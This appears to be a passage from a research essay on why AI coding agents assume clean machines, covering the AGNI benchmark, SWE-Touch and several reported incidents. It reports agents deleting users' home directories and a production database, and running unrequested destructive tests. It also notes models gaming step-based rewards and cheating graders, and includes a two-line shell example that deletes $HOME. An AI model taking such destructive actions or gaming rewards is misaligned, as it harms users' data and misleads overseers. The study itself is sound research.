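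Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) provide more examples of this kind in *Implicit Intelligence*. They tested 16 models on 205 requests to an iPhone that a language model simulated from a written specification. The agent knew which settings and actions existed but had to request current values. Each scenario had requirements that the user did not state but would expect the agent to discover. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all of them in 48.3% of scenarios.

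In one scenario, the user wanted help with captions during a lecture, and most agents turned on captions on the phone. With a single request, they could have learned that the phone was sending its output to an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. Agents failed to check where the output was going in 73% of the scenarios with this kind of connection. In another scenario, 68% of agents archived old documents at the user's request without reading the status field, which marked some of the documents as awaiting legal review.

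These percentages show that agents skip easy, available checks that would settle the question, but they don't measure how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and they analysed failures only in runs that had met some of the requirements.

Some failures could come from either not looking at the evidence or not using it. One user wants to share a pair of earbuds with a colleague, so both earbuds must play the full sound at the same volume. Across 11 models, 89% of agents switched on the setting that sends the full sound to both sides, but only 11% also corrected the balance between left and right. A single request returns both values. Agents that changed only the first setting may have seen the wrong balance and left it, or may never have made the request. The published percentages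 combine these two groups.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures on long tasks and separates false assumptions from failures to detect the state of the environment. For example, it lists under false assumptions an agent that took certain files to be the user's without checking who owned them, and another that wrote database queries as if every table had a `created_at` column. In one case of failure to detect the environment's state, an agent's command failed for lack of permission and the agent carried on as if it had worked. The agent had received an explicit error message, so even a visible fault does not guarantee a correction.

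In Terminus, one of the harnesses that Engländer and colleagues used, an agent may send several quick commands together and sees the screen only after the last one. It can therefore copy `data` into `archive` and delete `data` with three commands, without seeing any output in between. If it has not listed the folder earlier in the session, it gets its first useful output after `rm` has deleted the originals. The agent must then have sent such a command because of what it expected before the run, or because its training never made checking worthwhile.

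## What happens when training environments are varied

If agents expect typical machines because they never met any other kind in training, then training them in atypical containers should change how they behave. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Successful Strategies Fail* by building several thousand command-line tasks in which one assumption behind a known solution is false. They measured how seven models coped with some of these tasks and trained two smaller models on others.

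### How AGNI makes an assumption false

AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) starts from tasks that an agent can already do. GPT-5.5 attempts an ordinary task eight times. If at least one attempt passes, GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists assumptions they relied on that the instructions didn't guarantee, such as that a folder is writable or that a tool behaves a certain way. It then proposes changes to the machine that would each make one of these assumptions false, and builds the most promising. The instructions and the grader stay the same, and the agent isn't told that the machine has changed.

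AGNI keeps an altered task only if the original reference solution now fails, a revised one passes, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once in eight new attempts. GPT-5.5 then reads these attempts, and AGNI discards the task if any attempt succeeded without dealing with the change or involved trying to cheat the grader.

In one task, the agent has to pack `app.log` and `error.log` into a compressed archive with no folder names in front of them, then extract `error.log` and record its checksum. On the original machine, an ordinary `tar` command is enough. The altered machine has an environment variable called `TAR_OPTIONS`, a setting that `tar` inherits from the session that starts it. This setting makes `tar` put `raw/` before each name, so the archive contains `raw/error.log` and an attempt to extract `error.log` fails. Somebody could easily have left such a setting behind after an earlier job.

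Singh and colleagues describe two runs of this task by the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. In both, the agent got a message that `error.log` was not in the archive and saw the `raw/` prefix when it listed the contents. In one run, the agent suspected that an inherited variable was the cause, rebuilt the archive with it cleared, checked the names and passed all four tests. In the other, the agent recognised that the names were wrong but ran the same command again and stopped with three tests failing.

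Other alterations produce no error. In one, the log files use a different text encoding, so an ordinary search for "ERROR" finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 noted that the zero counts looked suspicious, but it repeated the same kind of search and reported that the logs contained none of the search terms.

### Seven models on altered machines

Singh and colleagues evaluated models on 140 task pairs based on Endless Terminals, a set of generated tasks from Gandhi and colleagues, 118 based on the lighter version of Terminal-Bench, and 87 based on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each model attempted each task five times. The adaptation gap is the success rate in the original environment minus the success rate after one assumption is made false. It averaged 30.7 percentage points on the Endless Terminals pairs, 26.0 on the lighter Terminal-Bench pairs, and 16.5 on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 pairs.

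The table shows results on the Endless Terminals pairs. The last column divides altered success by original success, a rough measure of how much of its ability a model keeps after the change.

| Model | Original | Altered | Gap in points | Altered ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 66% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 81% |
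| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 37% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 49% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 37% |

A model's success on ordinary tasks is a poor predictor of its success on altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the original machines but trailed it by 12 on the altered ones. Extra reasoning often helped, but not always. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, but Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and dropped about 4 points at high. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest gap in the table with its reasoning switched off.

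These gaps don't predict how much worse an agent will do on a real machine, because every altered task contains a change that defeats a known solution. If 5% of real jobs ran into such a change and the rest went as usual, an average gap of 30.7 points would lower overall success by about 1.5 points. AGNI shows what happens when an assumption that matters turns out to be false, but nobody has measured how often that happens in real jobs.

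### From noticing to diagnosing

Singh and colleagues also ran the altered Endless Terminals tasks with instructions that stated the change but gave no advice on how to handle it. This recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models, so the models usually had the skill to do the task on the altered machine. However, stating the change helps an agent more than inspecting the machine would, because it singles out the one relevant fact from everything a listing might show.

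To find where the other runs went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.5 read each one and mark whether the agent had recognised something unexpected, identified the cause, and changed its method in a way that got past the obstacle. As agents, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and successfully changed its method in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20.

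The comparison isn't quite fair to Grok-4.20, which ran in a non-reasoning mode while GPT-5.5 ran at high effort. A model that writes less reasoning gives the judge less evidence of a diagnosis, and the judge was also one of the models being compared. But a change of method is visible in the commands themselves, and the difference there was just as large. In 40.7% of its runs, Grok-4.20 repeated an approach that had already failed, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

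Every model was more likely to succeed after changing its method if it had first identified the cause of the problem. Grok-4.20 passed 64% of the runs in which it did so, compared with 20% of those in which it changed its method without a diagnosis. The difference may be partly because problems that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix.

These results support the third explanation, that agents fail to use evidence they have seen, but the failure came later than in the planted-solution experiments. Agents in those experiments often passed over a useful file without mentioning it, whereas here they mostly noticed the change but failed to work out what it meant. One likely reason is that AGNI's changes get in the way of the task, while an agent can finish without opening a file that contains the answer. If so, agents should respond to ordinary clutter more as they did to the planted file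 than as they did to the broken `tar` command, because clutter doesn't get in the way either.

### Training on altered machines

For the training experiment, Singh and colleagues divided 8,000 of Gandhi and colleagues' tasks in half and used AGNI to produce altered versions of one half. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three sets of equal size. The ordinary set contained all 8,000 original tasks. One varied set replaced half of them with their altered versions. The other contained 4,000 tasks, each in both its original and altered form. None of the sets included the test tasks.

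The experiments mainly used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task, as Du and colleagues' training does. Some used ECHO, which also trains the model, with a small weight, to predict what the terminal will print.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original | Altered | Gap in points | Altered ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
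| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, half the tasks altered | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, same tasks in both forms | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |

Altering the tasks reduced the model's success by about four fifths both before and after ordinary GRPO training. The gap in points grew from about 29 to 46 mostly because success on unaltered tasks rose from 36.3 to 56.9, so it exaggerates how much worse the model became at coping with change. The gap also understates the benefit of varied training, because it was almost the same after that training as in the untrained model (28.6 points against 29.2), even though success on altered tasks had nearly quadrupled.

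Ordinary GRPO training in unaltered containers left the ratio at 20%, so the model became better at the tasks without becoming better or worse at handling a false assumption. The ratios before and after training are only approximately equal, since with 140 test pairs chance could move the altered figures by two or three points. Still, one version of the container explanation holds that clean training makes agents more brittle, in which case the ratio should have fallen, and it did not. This agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that inspection increased during training. However, Qwen3-8B may already have become brittle before this training began.

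The container explanation fits the ECHO result less well. The model trained on the same unaltered tasks as with ordinary GRPO, yet its ratio almost doubled, so an agent can become more adaptable without training on an altered machine. Learning to predict the output of commands may help a model notice sooner when something is wrong, although Singh and colleagues did not test this.

Varied training raised the ratio further, to 49%, and barely reduced performance on the original tasks. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, showed the same pattern. Compared with training on ordinary tasks alone, training on tasks in both forms raised its success on altered tasks from 24.6% to 35.5% and its ratio from 38% to 53%.

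Half the tasks in each varied set were altered, far more than the share of awkward jobs an agent would meet in most real work. By the earlier formula for when a check is worth making, a much smaller share might be enough. The experiment did not vary the share, so it doesn't show whether altering 1% or 5% of tasks would produce most of the benefit.

### Rewarding the steps as well as the result

Since the stronger models were better at diagnosis, Singh and colleagues tried to teach diagnosis directly. They required Qwen3-8B to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding this requirement to a model already trained on both forms of each task raised its success rate on altered tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%. A model trained with the labels from the start reached 37.9% on altered tasks and 64.3% on the original tasks, so its altered-task rate was 59% of its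 original-task rate.

Rewarding particular steps did not raise success on altered tasks. When the model was rewarded for recovering from errors and verifying the result, it verified its work after its last change in 87.3% of runs, up from 49.4%, but success on altered tasks stayed at 38.0%. Another reward was for trying new fixes after a failure, provided that the model had labelled a step as diagnosing or revising. With this reward, the model diagnosed or revised soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%. However, the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, even though the reward included a penalty for failed commands, and success on altered tasks dropped to 25.1%.

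These rewards depended on labels and command patterns because a program can't easily tell whether a diagnosis is right. The model learned to produce the patterns. Similarly, Yao and colleagues rewarded agents for verifying their work and saw no improvement in scores. If an environment makes agents fail when they act on a false assumption, it rewards correct diagnoses without anyone having to define them. This is a good reason to vary the environment instead of changing the reward.

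### What AGNI does not vary

AGNI requires the original solution to fail after an alteration, which excludes the kind of clutter in the `archive` example. If the grader checked only the requested result, the original solution would still pass after overwriting last year's files, and AGNI would reject the alteration as having no effect. An agent trained on AGNI's tasks therefore gets practice with obstacles but little or no practice with things it could destroy. Developers would have to change the grader as well as the machine to include tasks of the second kind.

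GPT-5.5 also created the alterations for both training and testing. In each set, it identified the assumptions, devised and wrote the changes, and judged the outcome. The gains carried over to tasks based on the lighter Terminal-Bench, where Qwen3-8B's success on altered tasks rose from 2.7% after ordinary training to 5.0% after training on both the original and altered forms. But both success rates are very low, and GPT-5.5 had devised those alterations too. The model may have learned to adapt in general, or it may have learned to handle the kinds of changes GPT-5.5 tends to devise. Testing it on changes collected from real machines would help to distinguish the two.

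Singh and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to rate how plausible the evaluation's alterations were. It gave 72% of the 345 alterations at least four points out of five, but only 27 received the top score, which was for documented or widely recognised kinds of failure. GPT-5.5 also invented the alterations, so its ratings are weak evidence that they are realistic. The trained models have 8 and 14 billion parameters, and a leading model that already copes with most alterations has less to gain from this training.

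### Noise and random variation

Other researchers choose the kinds of disturbance in advance. Singh and colleagues describe *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) as training tool-using agents with disturbances drawn from predefined families and rewarding them for completing the task. They argue that this approach suits a terminal less well, because which disturbances matter there depends on how a particular agent does the task. For example, setting `TAR_OPTIONS` has no effect on an agent that never uses `tar`.

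The older form of the idea comes from robotics, where engineers call it domain randomization. A robot can practise far more in a simulator than in a laboratory, but no simulator matches the real world exactly, and the robot may learn to rely on whatever the simulator gets wrong. Engineers therefore randomly vary the simulated friction, weights, lighting and colours between attempts. A robot that can cope with all these variations is more likely to handle the real world as another variation, even if no single simulation was accurate.

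The same reasoning applies to containers, but they are harder to randomize. Friction is a number, so an engineer can draw it at random from a range that surely includes the true value, but no such number describes how four years of use change a laptop. Most randomly added files and settings would not affect any task, so the agent would learn to ignore them. AGNI avoids this problem by starting from what a successful run relied on. However, random variation can include conditions that neither people nor GPT-5.5 would have thought of as assumptions.

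### Users who edit while the agent works

OpenAI used a narrower variation in training GPT-5.3-Codex. It had observed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the run. A request such as "reset the branch" can then lead an agent to run a command that discards those edits. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a second model play the user and make conflicting edits while GPT-5.3-Codex worked, and rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex for not reverting them. OpenAI also instructed the model, in its command-line product, to raise such conflicts with the user before continuing, and built an evaluation of whether a model preserves the user's changes.

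OpenAI's training goes beyond AGNI in one respect, because the reward depends on something the user would lose. The agent therefore has a reason to protect it even when the task would succeed either way. In the earlier formula, OpenAI made both the chance of a false assumption and the loss greater than zero, but only for the assumption that nobody else is editing the files.

That assumption is often false. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of real coding sessions with agents and found that 59.0% contained changes to the project attributed to the user. It then tested how nine models respond to such changes while repairing faults in 200 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified. Whenever an agent reached the relevant code, a simulated user edited it, up to three times, and sent a message about the edit. The edits averaged seven lines and looked reasonable, but each conflicted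 with the task, so even the correct repair would fail the tests if the edit remained.

Success fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points when edits to the code conflicted with the task. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, and Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Seven of the models also received edits that did not conflict with the task. Their average success changed by 0.1 points with those edits, but fell by 7.2 points with the conflicting ones. The agents therefore had trouble when the new code was wrong for the task, not simply when another person interrupted them.

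Tan and colleagues also found that in 63.3% of runs where a model failed a task it had solved without the edits, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. Announcing the edit did not reliably help. All four models compared did worse when the edit was made without notice, and three did slightly worse still when a message announced it. On DeepSWE's longer tasks, even the two steadiest models lost 8 and 10 points, though these figures are rough because there were only 25 tasks.

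An agent generally passes a *SWE-Touch* task only by undoing the user's edit or working around it, whereas OpenAI's training rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex for leaving such edits in place. A model that followed OpenAI's reward too literally would therefore do badly on *SWE-Touch*. Training a model to score well on *SWE-Touch* might instead teach it to overrule its users. GPT-5.5 counteracted the final edit in 90% of the runs that Tan and colleagues sampled, so if it had the same training as GPT-5.3-Codex, that training did not make it deferential.

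In such a case, a user would usually want the agent to say that the new code conflicts with the request and ask which of the two to keep. OpenAI's added instructions tell the agent to do this, but *SWE-Touch* scores agents only on the final tests. Tan and colleagues suggest training on a mixture of helpful, incomplete and conflicting edits, and rewarding the agent for asking when necessary, so that it doesn't learn to always accept edits or always revert them.

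### The Codex deletions of July 2026

A training change aimed at one assumption leaves the others in place. In July 2026, five months after OpenAI described the training of GPT-5.3-Codex, users began to report that the company's newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted their files. The Indian Express collected several of these reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026), including one from Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company and said he had lost almost everything on his Mac. The newspaper cautioned that there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault.

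OpenAI soon accepted some of the blame. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its Codex team, wrote on 16 July that OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports of deletions. He said the deletions most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model would try to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary directory and delete the real `$HOME` by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026).

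`HOME` is an environment variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, where most people keep nearly all their files. Pointing it at a temporary folder is a sensible precaution, because it stops a program under test from changing the user's real settings. Sottiaux's post does not give the commands, but two lines are enough to produce the mistake:

```
HOME=$(mktemp -d) ./run-tests
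rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line creates a temporary folder and uses it as `HOME` for that command only. By the second line, `HOME` has its usual value again, so `rm` deletes the user's home directory. Whoever wrote these lines assumed that `HOME` still pointed to the temporary folder, and printing its value before running `rm` would have shown that it didn't.

In a training container, the same mistake would probably have no consequences, because the home directory there is likely to hold little that the task or its grader needs. This fits the reinforcement learning explanation well, but OpenAI has not linked the deletions to its training environments, and a simple shell programming mistake would look the same.

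At first OpenAI announced measures that did not involve retraining. According to Sottiaux, quoted by Slashdot, OpenAI would update the developer message, which contains its standing instructions to the model, and guide more users towards safer permission modes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* adds that OpenAI planned further safeguards and a post-mortem.

The accounts of the fix are secondhand. According to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a 20 August briefing that relays another report by The Decoder, Codex now checks the target of any deletion before running the command. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an unsigned summary, lists three measures: an instruction not to reuse system environment variables, stronger automatic checks on risky deletions,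 and more reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour.

If the summary is accurate, OpenAI changed the prompt, the harness and the model's training, so fewer deletions afterwards would not show that the training had worked. It is also not known whether the new training put agents in environments where a user could lose something of value, as the simulated user could, or only penalised dangerous commands. The difference matters for agents' other assumptions about their environment, because a penalty for `rm -rf "$HOME"` does not stop an agent from overwriting a user's old files with `cp`.

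### Making the assumption true

A developer can also give the agent the kind of machine it expects, instead of changing its expectations. To do this, the developer can run each job in a new container, collect the result and delete the container. The cloud version of Codex already works this way.

There is a strong case for running agents in disposable containers. Doing so works with existing models, and it also protects against faulty assumptions that nobody has thought of, which neither AGNI nor a simulated user is guaranteed to do. The worst outcome in a disposable container is a failed task, as in training, so skipping a check that rarely matters is again the right habit.

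The July deletions give this some support. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, states that every reported case involved full access with no sandbox, and that none occurred under Codex's sandbox or its approval settings. This is a practitioner's reading of public complaints, and Sottiaux says more cautiously that the problem "most commonly" occurred without those protections. Nobody has published how many people use each mode. But it is clear how the sandbox would prevent such deletions, because by default it blocks edits outside the project folder, and a home directory is outside it.

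Isolation only helps while it is in place, and people have reasons to remove it. OpenAI lets users approve running a command with full access when the model can't run it inside the sandbox. Network access is also off by default, so a job that needs to install something may require an exception. The jobs that most often need exceptions are probably those that depend on the particular machine, where assumptions about a typical machine are least reliable.

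Isolation can also fail because somebody built it on a false assumption. In the September incident, the test copy's folders led back to the live files, so the copy was never really separate. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a more direct case. Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, was annoyed that his agents left so much junk in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. He asked Claude Fable to write a script that would give each agent its own folder there and delete that folder afterwards.

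During the work, the harness switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That model tested whether the script would flag the home directory as too dangerous to delete, and it did. The test's cleanup step then reused the same variable, which still held the home directory's path, and deleted the directory. Guillemot recovered most of his data from version control, session logs and other records. The junk that prompted the script is also relevant, because an agent that has only worked in containers that disappear has had no reason to tidy up. On a machine that persists, its leftovers become clutter that the next agent doesn't expect.

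For some jobs, a disposable container can't hold what needs protecting. Production data exists in one place, and work on it is useful only if the changes last. The PocketOS agent deleted its volume through a request to the hosting company, and a container would not have prevented this if the access token was inside it. In July, the developer Bruno Lemos reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted his production database, which Vaughan attributes to "destructive integration tests" that the model ran without being asked. Protecting such data requires credentials with narrower permissions, backups, and delays such as the 48 hours that Railway introduced.

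If the container starts from the latest commit, the user's uncommitted edits are safe, but the agent doesn't see them and may spend an hour repairing code that the user has already rewritten. Files that version control ignores, such as a `.env` with the project's settings, will also be missing. If the container has direct access to the live project folder, the agent can see all the files there, but it can also destroy them.

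Copying the whole folder, including uncommitted edits, avoids both problems at the start of the job, but not at the end if the user has kept working in the meantime. Someone then has to combine the two sets of changes. If the agent does this, it has to choose, as in *SWE-Touch*, between its own repair and code that the user has just written.

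## How to tell the effect of text from the effect of containers

Isolation protects a machine whatever the cause of an agent's assumptions, but a developer who wants to change those assumptions needs to know their source. Adding real file listings to a pretraining corpus, for example, may do little for an agent that learned in containers that checking is never useful. An agent could learn the most harmful assumption, that a machine has no leftover files, from either written text or training containers, so overwriting an old `archive` folder doesn't show where it learned this. The two sources differ on some other details.

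### Where the two sources disagree

A model's defaults should match a tutorial reader's machine if it learned them from tutorials, or the containers it was trained in if it learned them there.

| Detail | Default from written text | Default from training containers |
|---|---|---|
| User account | An ordinary user who types `sudo` for administrative steps | The administrator account, root |
| Project folder | A home folder or an example name such as `my-project` | One fixed path, such as `/testbed` |
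| Software | A package that the reader has just installed | Whatever the image contains |
| Other activity | Seldom mentioned | No other users or processes |
| Version control | A fresh download of the project | No uncommitted edits |

The first two rows are more useful than the last, which doesn't help because a fresh download also has no uncommitted edits. Defaults learned from text should also vary with the request. Tutorials for Windows and macOS put the home folder in different places, and a beginner's question resembles different pages than a terse note between engineers does. An agent that learned from containers should guess the same path and account however the request is written. To see this difference, researchers would have to omit the working folder and user account from the prompt, since an agent given this information doesn't need to guess.

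A natural test is to put agents on a machine with no `/testbed` folder and count how often they try to enter it. The experiments on agents described so far mostly counted solved tasks, inspections and edits, so we can't tell from them which path or account an agent assumed first. Even if agents did try to enter `/testbed`, they could have learned to do so from text rather than from working in containers. Pretraining text includes Dockerfiles, many of which use root and a fixed folder. Researchers also publish records of agent runs, so a newer model may have read about `/testbed` before it ran a command.

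Developers could separate the two effects by using invented folder names. They could train one copy of a model in containers where the project is in `/velmora` and another in containers where it is in `/tarnick`, then give both copies the same tasks on an ordinary laptop. If each copy tries the folder name from its own training, it must have learned this from the containers. To test the effect of text, developers could put an invented folder name into a batch of tutorials before pretraining.

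Single incidents are much harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's habit of redefining `HOME`, which led to the deletions of July 2026, could have come from human-written test scripts, and reinforcement learning in containers could have left it unchanged.

### Experiments that change a familiar default

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on eleven tasks, including arithmetic, programming and chess, keeping the method the same but changing a familiar condition. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly every time in ordinary base 10, but only 23.4% of the time in base 9, where the digit 9 does not exist and 8 + 1 is written 10. It had understood the instruction, since it could name the number after a given one in base 9 with 90% accuracy.

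The results for other bases point to text as the source. GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use often, but only 38.4% in base 11. If performance depended on closeness to base 10, bases 9 and 11 should have been the easiest. Wu and colleagues infer that models do better under conditions common in their training text.

They also told models to imagine a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4's accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 58.4% to 18.6%. Some of this drop may have come from GPT-4 misunderstanding the instruction, because it passed the matching comprehension check only 78.1% of the time. In base-9 arithmetic, 16 worked examples raised GPT-4's score from 38.6% to 88.4% when it reasoned step by step, so a few demonstrations can largely overcome a default learned from text.

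McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted such failures from the way models learn. They tested GPT-4 on rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. It decoded the text correctly 51% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, although the procedure is the same. It translated sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy and into a rare variant with 23%. When it had to count 29 letters, it answered 30, which people write more often.

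McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, only one output would fit the input, and it wouldn't matter how common that output was. A model that has learned it imperfectly assigns some probability to several outputs and favors the ones that are common in text. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should follow this pattern, not that models carry out the calculation.

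The rule also applies to machines, with the state of the machine as the output and whatever the agent has seen as the input. In the invented figures used earlier, there were 18 texts about clean machines for every text about a cluttered one, but only 0.9 clean machines for every cluttered machine. Suppose an agent sees a two-year-old log file, and that such files are nine times as common on cluttered machines. If the agent's prior matches the texts, it should put the odds at 2 to 1 that the machine is clean. If its prior matched the machines, it should put them at 10 to 1 that the machine is cluttered. The first agent has used the evidence correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion, so a strong enough prior can look like a failure to use evidence.

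The models in these experiments are more than three years old, so the results don't show what current models can do. The experiments also differ from an agent's situation because the prompt stated the changed condition, whereas nobody tells an agent that `archive` is full. The models tested were fully trained, but McCoy and colleagues analysed only next-word prediction and left later training for future work. They conjecture that pretraining shapes a model more than later training does because it lasts much longer, which is reasonable but untested in their experiments.

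AGNI, the 2026 system that makes one assumption behind a working solution false, applies the same design to real command lines. Singh and colleagues took the assumptions from GPT-5.5's runs, yet the seven models they tested ran into the altered part of the machine in 90.7–99.0% of runs. At most 2.7% of runs succeeded by going around it. Models from different companies therefore rely on many of the same assumptions, which might be because they trained on similar text or in similar containers, or because the task leaves few alternatives.

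AGNI can also test only some of the differences between what agents learn from text and what they learn from containers. Every assumption it breaks comes from a run that succeeded in the original container, so the assumption was true there. That includes assumptions an agent could learn from containers but not from tutorials, such as having root access, which AGNI's instructions to GPT-5.5 mention as a possibility. It excludes assumptions that are common in tutorials but false in containers, because an agent relying on one would already have failed in the original container.

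### When a model predicts what the machine will do

Some developers want to train agents without building real machines, by having a language model write the response to each command. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in this role. The researchers gave the models 400 cases, each with the current state of a small software system, a tool call and the tool's code, and had them predict the response and every change to the state. They ran the code to get the correct answers.

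In one case, the tool call marked a task as complete. In the state given in the prompt, the task's status was "in progress" and its completion time was empty, but DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted an error message saying the task was already completed, and no change to the state. Liu and colleagues think the most likely cause is the model's general knowledge of task-management software, which often refuses to complete a task twice. That is their interpretation of a single case, and they did not measure what the model had learned or where it had learned it.

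Two other models' errors on the same case suggest another possibility, that models too readily expect nothing to happen. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that an earlier task was blocking this one, and MiniMax-M2.7 predicted that the task did not exist. The three models invented different reasons, but all three reasons leave the state unchanged. Across the benchmark, the models predicted the final state correctly in 99–100% of cases where nothing changed, but in only 36–72% of cases with a single change. A bias toward expecting no change would produce this gap, although a change is also harder to predict exactly than no change.

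A tool call to return equipment gives stronger evidence of a shared default. Four models from four companies predicted the same new status for the equipment, a plausible word that appears nowhere in the tool's code. Either shared text or similar post-training could explain the agreement.

The benchmark also shows how easily the text and container explanations can merge. In cases with three or more changes that the models got wrong, and where the real action created new entries such as a log record, the models left out new entries 68–79% of the time. If a model like this simulated the machine during reinforcement learning, many of the traces of an agent's own actions would never appear. The agent would then be learning from another model's expectations, as it does in containers that a language model specifies.

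Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only been pretrained. They trained one version only on actions that changed something. When an action failed or changed nothing, this version never produced the right message and reported success instead. Before fine-tuning, the model had produced the right message 18% of the time. They trained another version on a mixture in which about a third of the actions failed or had no effect, and it got 78% of these messages right. The scoring required the exact wording, so the figures may exaggerate the difference. Even so, a few thousand examples were enough to give the model a default that pretraining had not, so the effect of fine-tuning needs to be measured separately from the effects of text and reinforcement learning.

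### Following one model through its training

To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test the same model after pretraining, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Each task should include an irreversible command whose safety depends on one fact about the machine, such as whether `archive` already has files in it. Each task would be run on two machines that are identical except that one is clean and the other has leftovers from earlier use. An agent could complete the task on either machine.

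To measure the model's prior, the researchers would first give it a record of a session that ends just after somebody has typed `ls archive`, and have it write the output a thousand times. The share of outputs that list files is an estimate of the probability the model assigns to the folder containing any. This is better than asking the model directly, since its answer may not match the commands it writes. The researchers would also need to compare this estimate with the true share of such folders that contain files, taken from a sample of working computers.

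This measure could become less reliable after reinforcement learning that leaves out the output of commands. Asking the model to state a percentage would give a second estimate and help show whether the first had gone wrong. The researchers should use several wordings, because Kauf and colleagues' plausibility scores depended heavily on wording.

The second measurement is how often the model checks the relevant fact before acting. The researchers would stop each session just before the irreversible command is due and see whether the model first runs a command that would reveal that fact. They should decide beforehand which commands count as checks. A model fresh from pretraining has not learned to act as an agent, so it would need sample sessions in its prompt, half with a check and half without. Later versions of the model should get the same samples. The tools must also stay the same, because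 adding an editing tool made agents less likely to follow up on a file they had seen.

A low rate of checking could still reflect either a confident prior or a weak habit. Stating in the prompt how often the folder is full on machines of this kind, at 1%, 10% or 50%, could separate the two. If the fine-tuned model starts checking at 10% and the final model only at 50%, reinforcement learning has raised the risk the model will accept, whatever its prior was. However, Wu and colleagues found that models do not always act on a condition stated in the prompt, so a model may ignore the stated rate.

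Researchers would need about 350 independent runs at each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of checking from 40% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated runs of one task resemble each other, so researchers would need many tasks as well as many runs.

A difference between the second and third stages would show that reinforcement learning had an effect, but not that clean containers caused it. Limits on the length of a run could also discourage checking. The researchers would therefore need to train three copies of the fine-tuned model:

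- one in clean containers;
- one in cluttered containers, with a grader that ignores damage to the leftovers;
- one in cluttered containers, with a grader that penalises such damage.

By the earlier formula, checking is worthwhile only in the last of these three, because the agent has nothing to lose in the other two. If checking became rarer by the same amount in all three, the clean containers would not be the cause.

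### What each view predicts

| View | How likely the model thinks a clean machine is | How often it checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | Too likely from pretraining onwards | Seldom from pretraining onwards |
| Containers alone | About right until reinforcement learning, then too likely | Often until reinforcement learning, then seldom |
| Mixed view | Too likely from pretraining onwards | Often after fine-tuning, seldom after reinforcement learning |
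| Unused evidence | No particular prediction | At any rate, but a check changes little about what it does next |

On the mixed view, training on text teaches the model to expect clean machines, and training in containers removes its habit of checking whether they are. This matches what each stage can most directly teach. Each effect would make the other worse, because a wrong expectation would do little harm if the model always checked, and rarely checking would do less harm if the model could tell when a check was needed.

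The container view could still be right if the model's prior stays the same, since clean containers might only remove the habit of checking. It would then differ from the mixed view only about the first stage, when the model, on the mixed view, already expects machines to be cleaner than they are. The mixed view also depends on the model having a habit of checking before reinforcement learning removes it. If the fine-tuned model hardly ever checked `archive`, text and demonstrations would be enough to explain the behaviour, and the containers would at most have failed to correct it.

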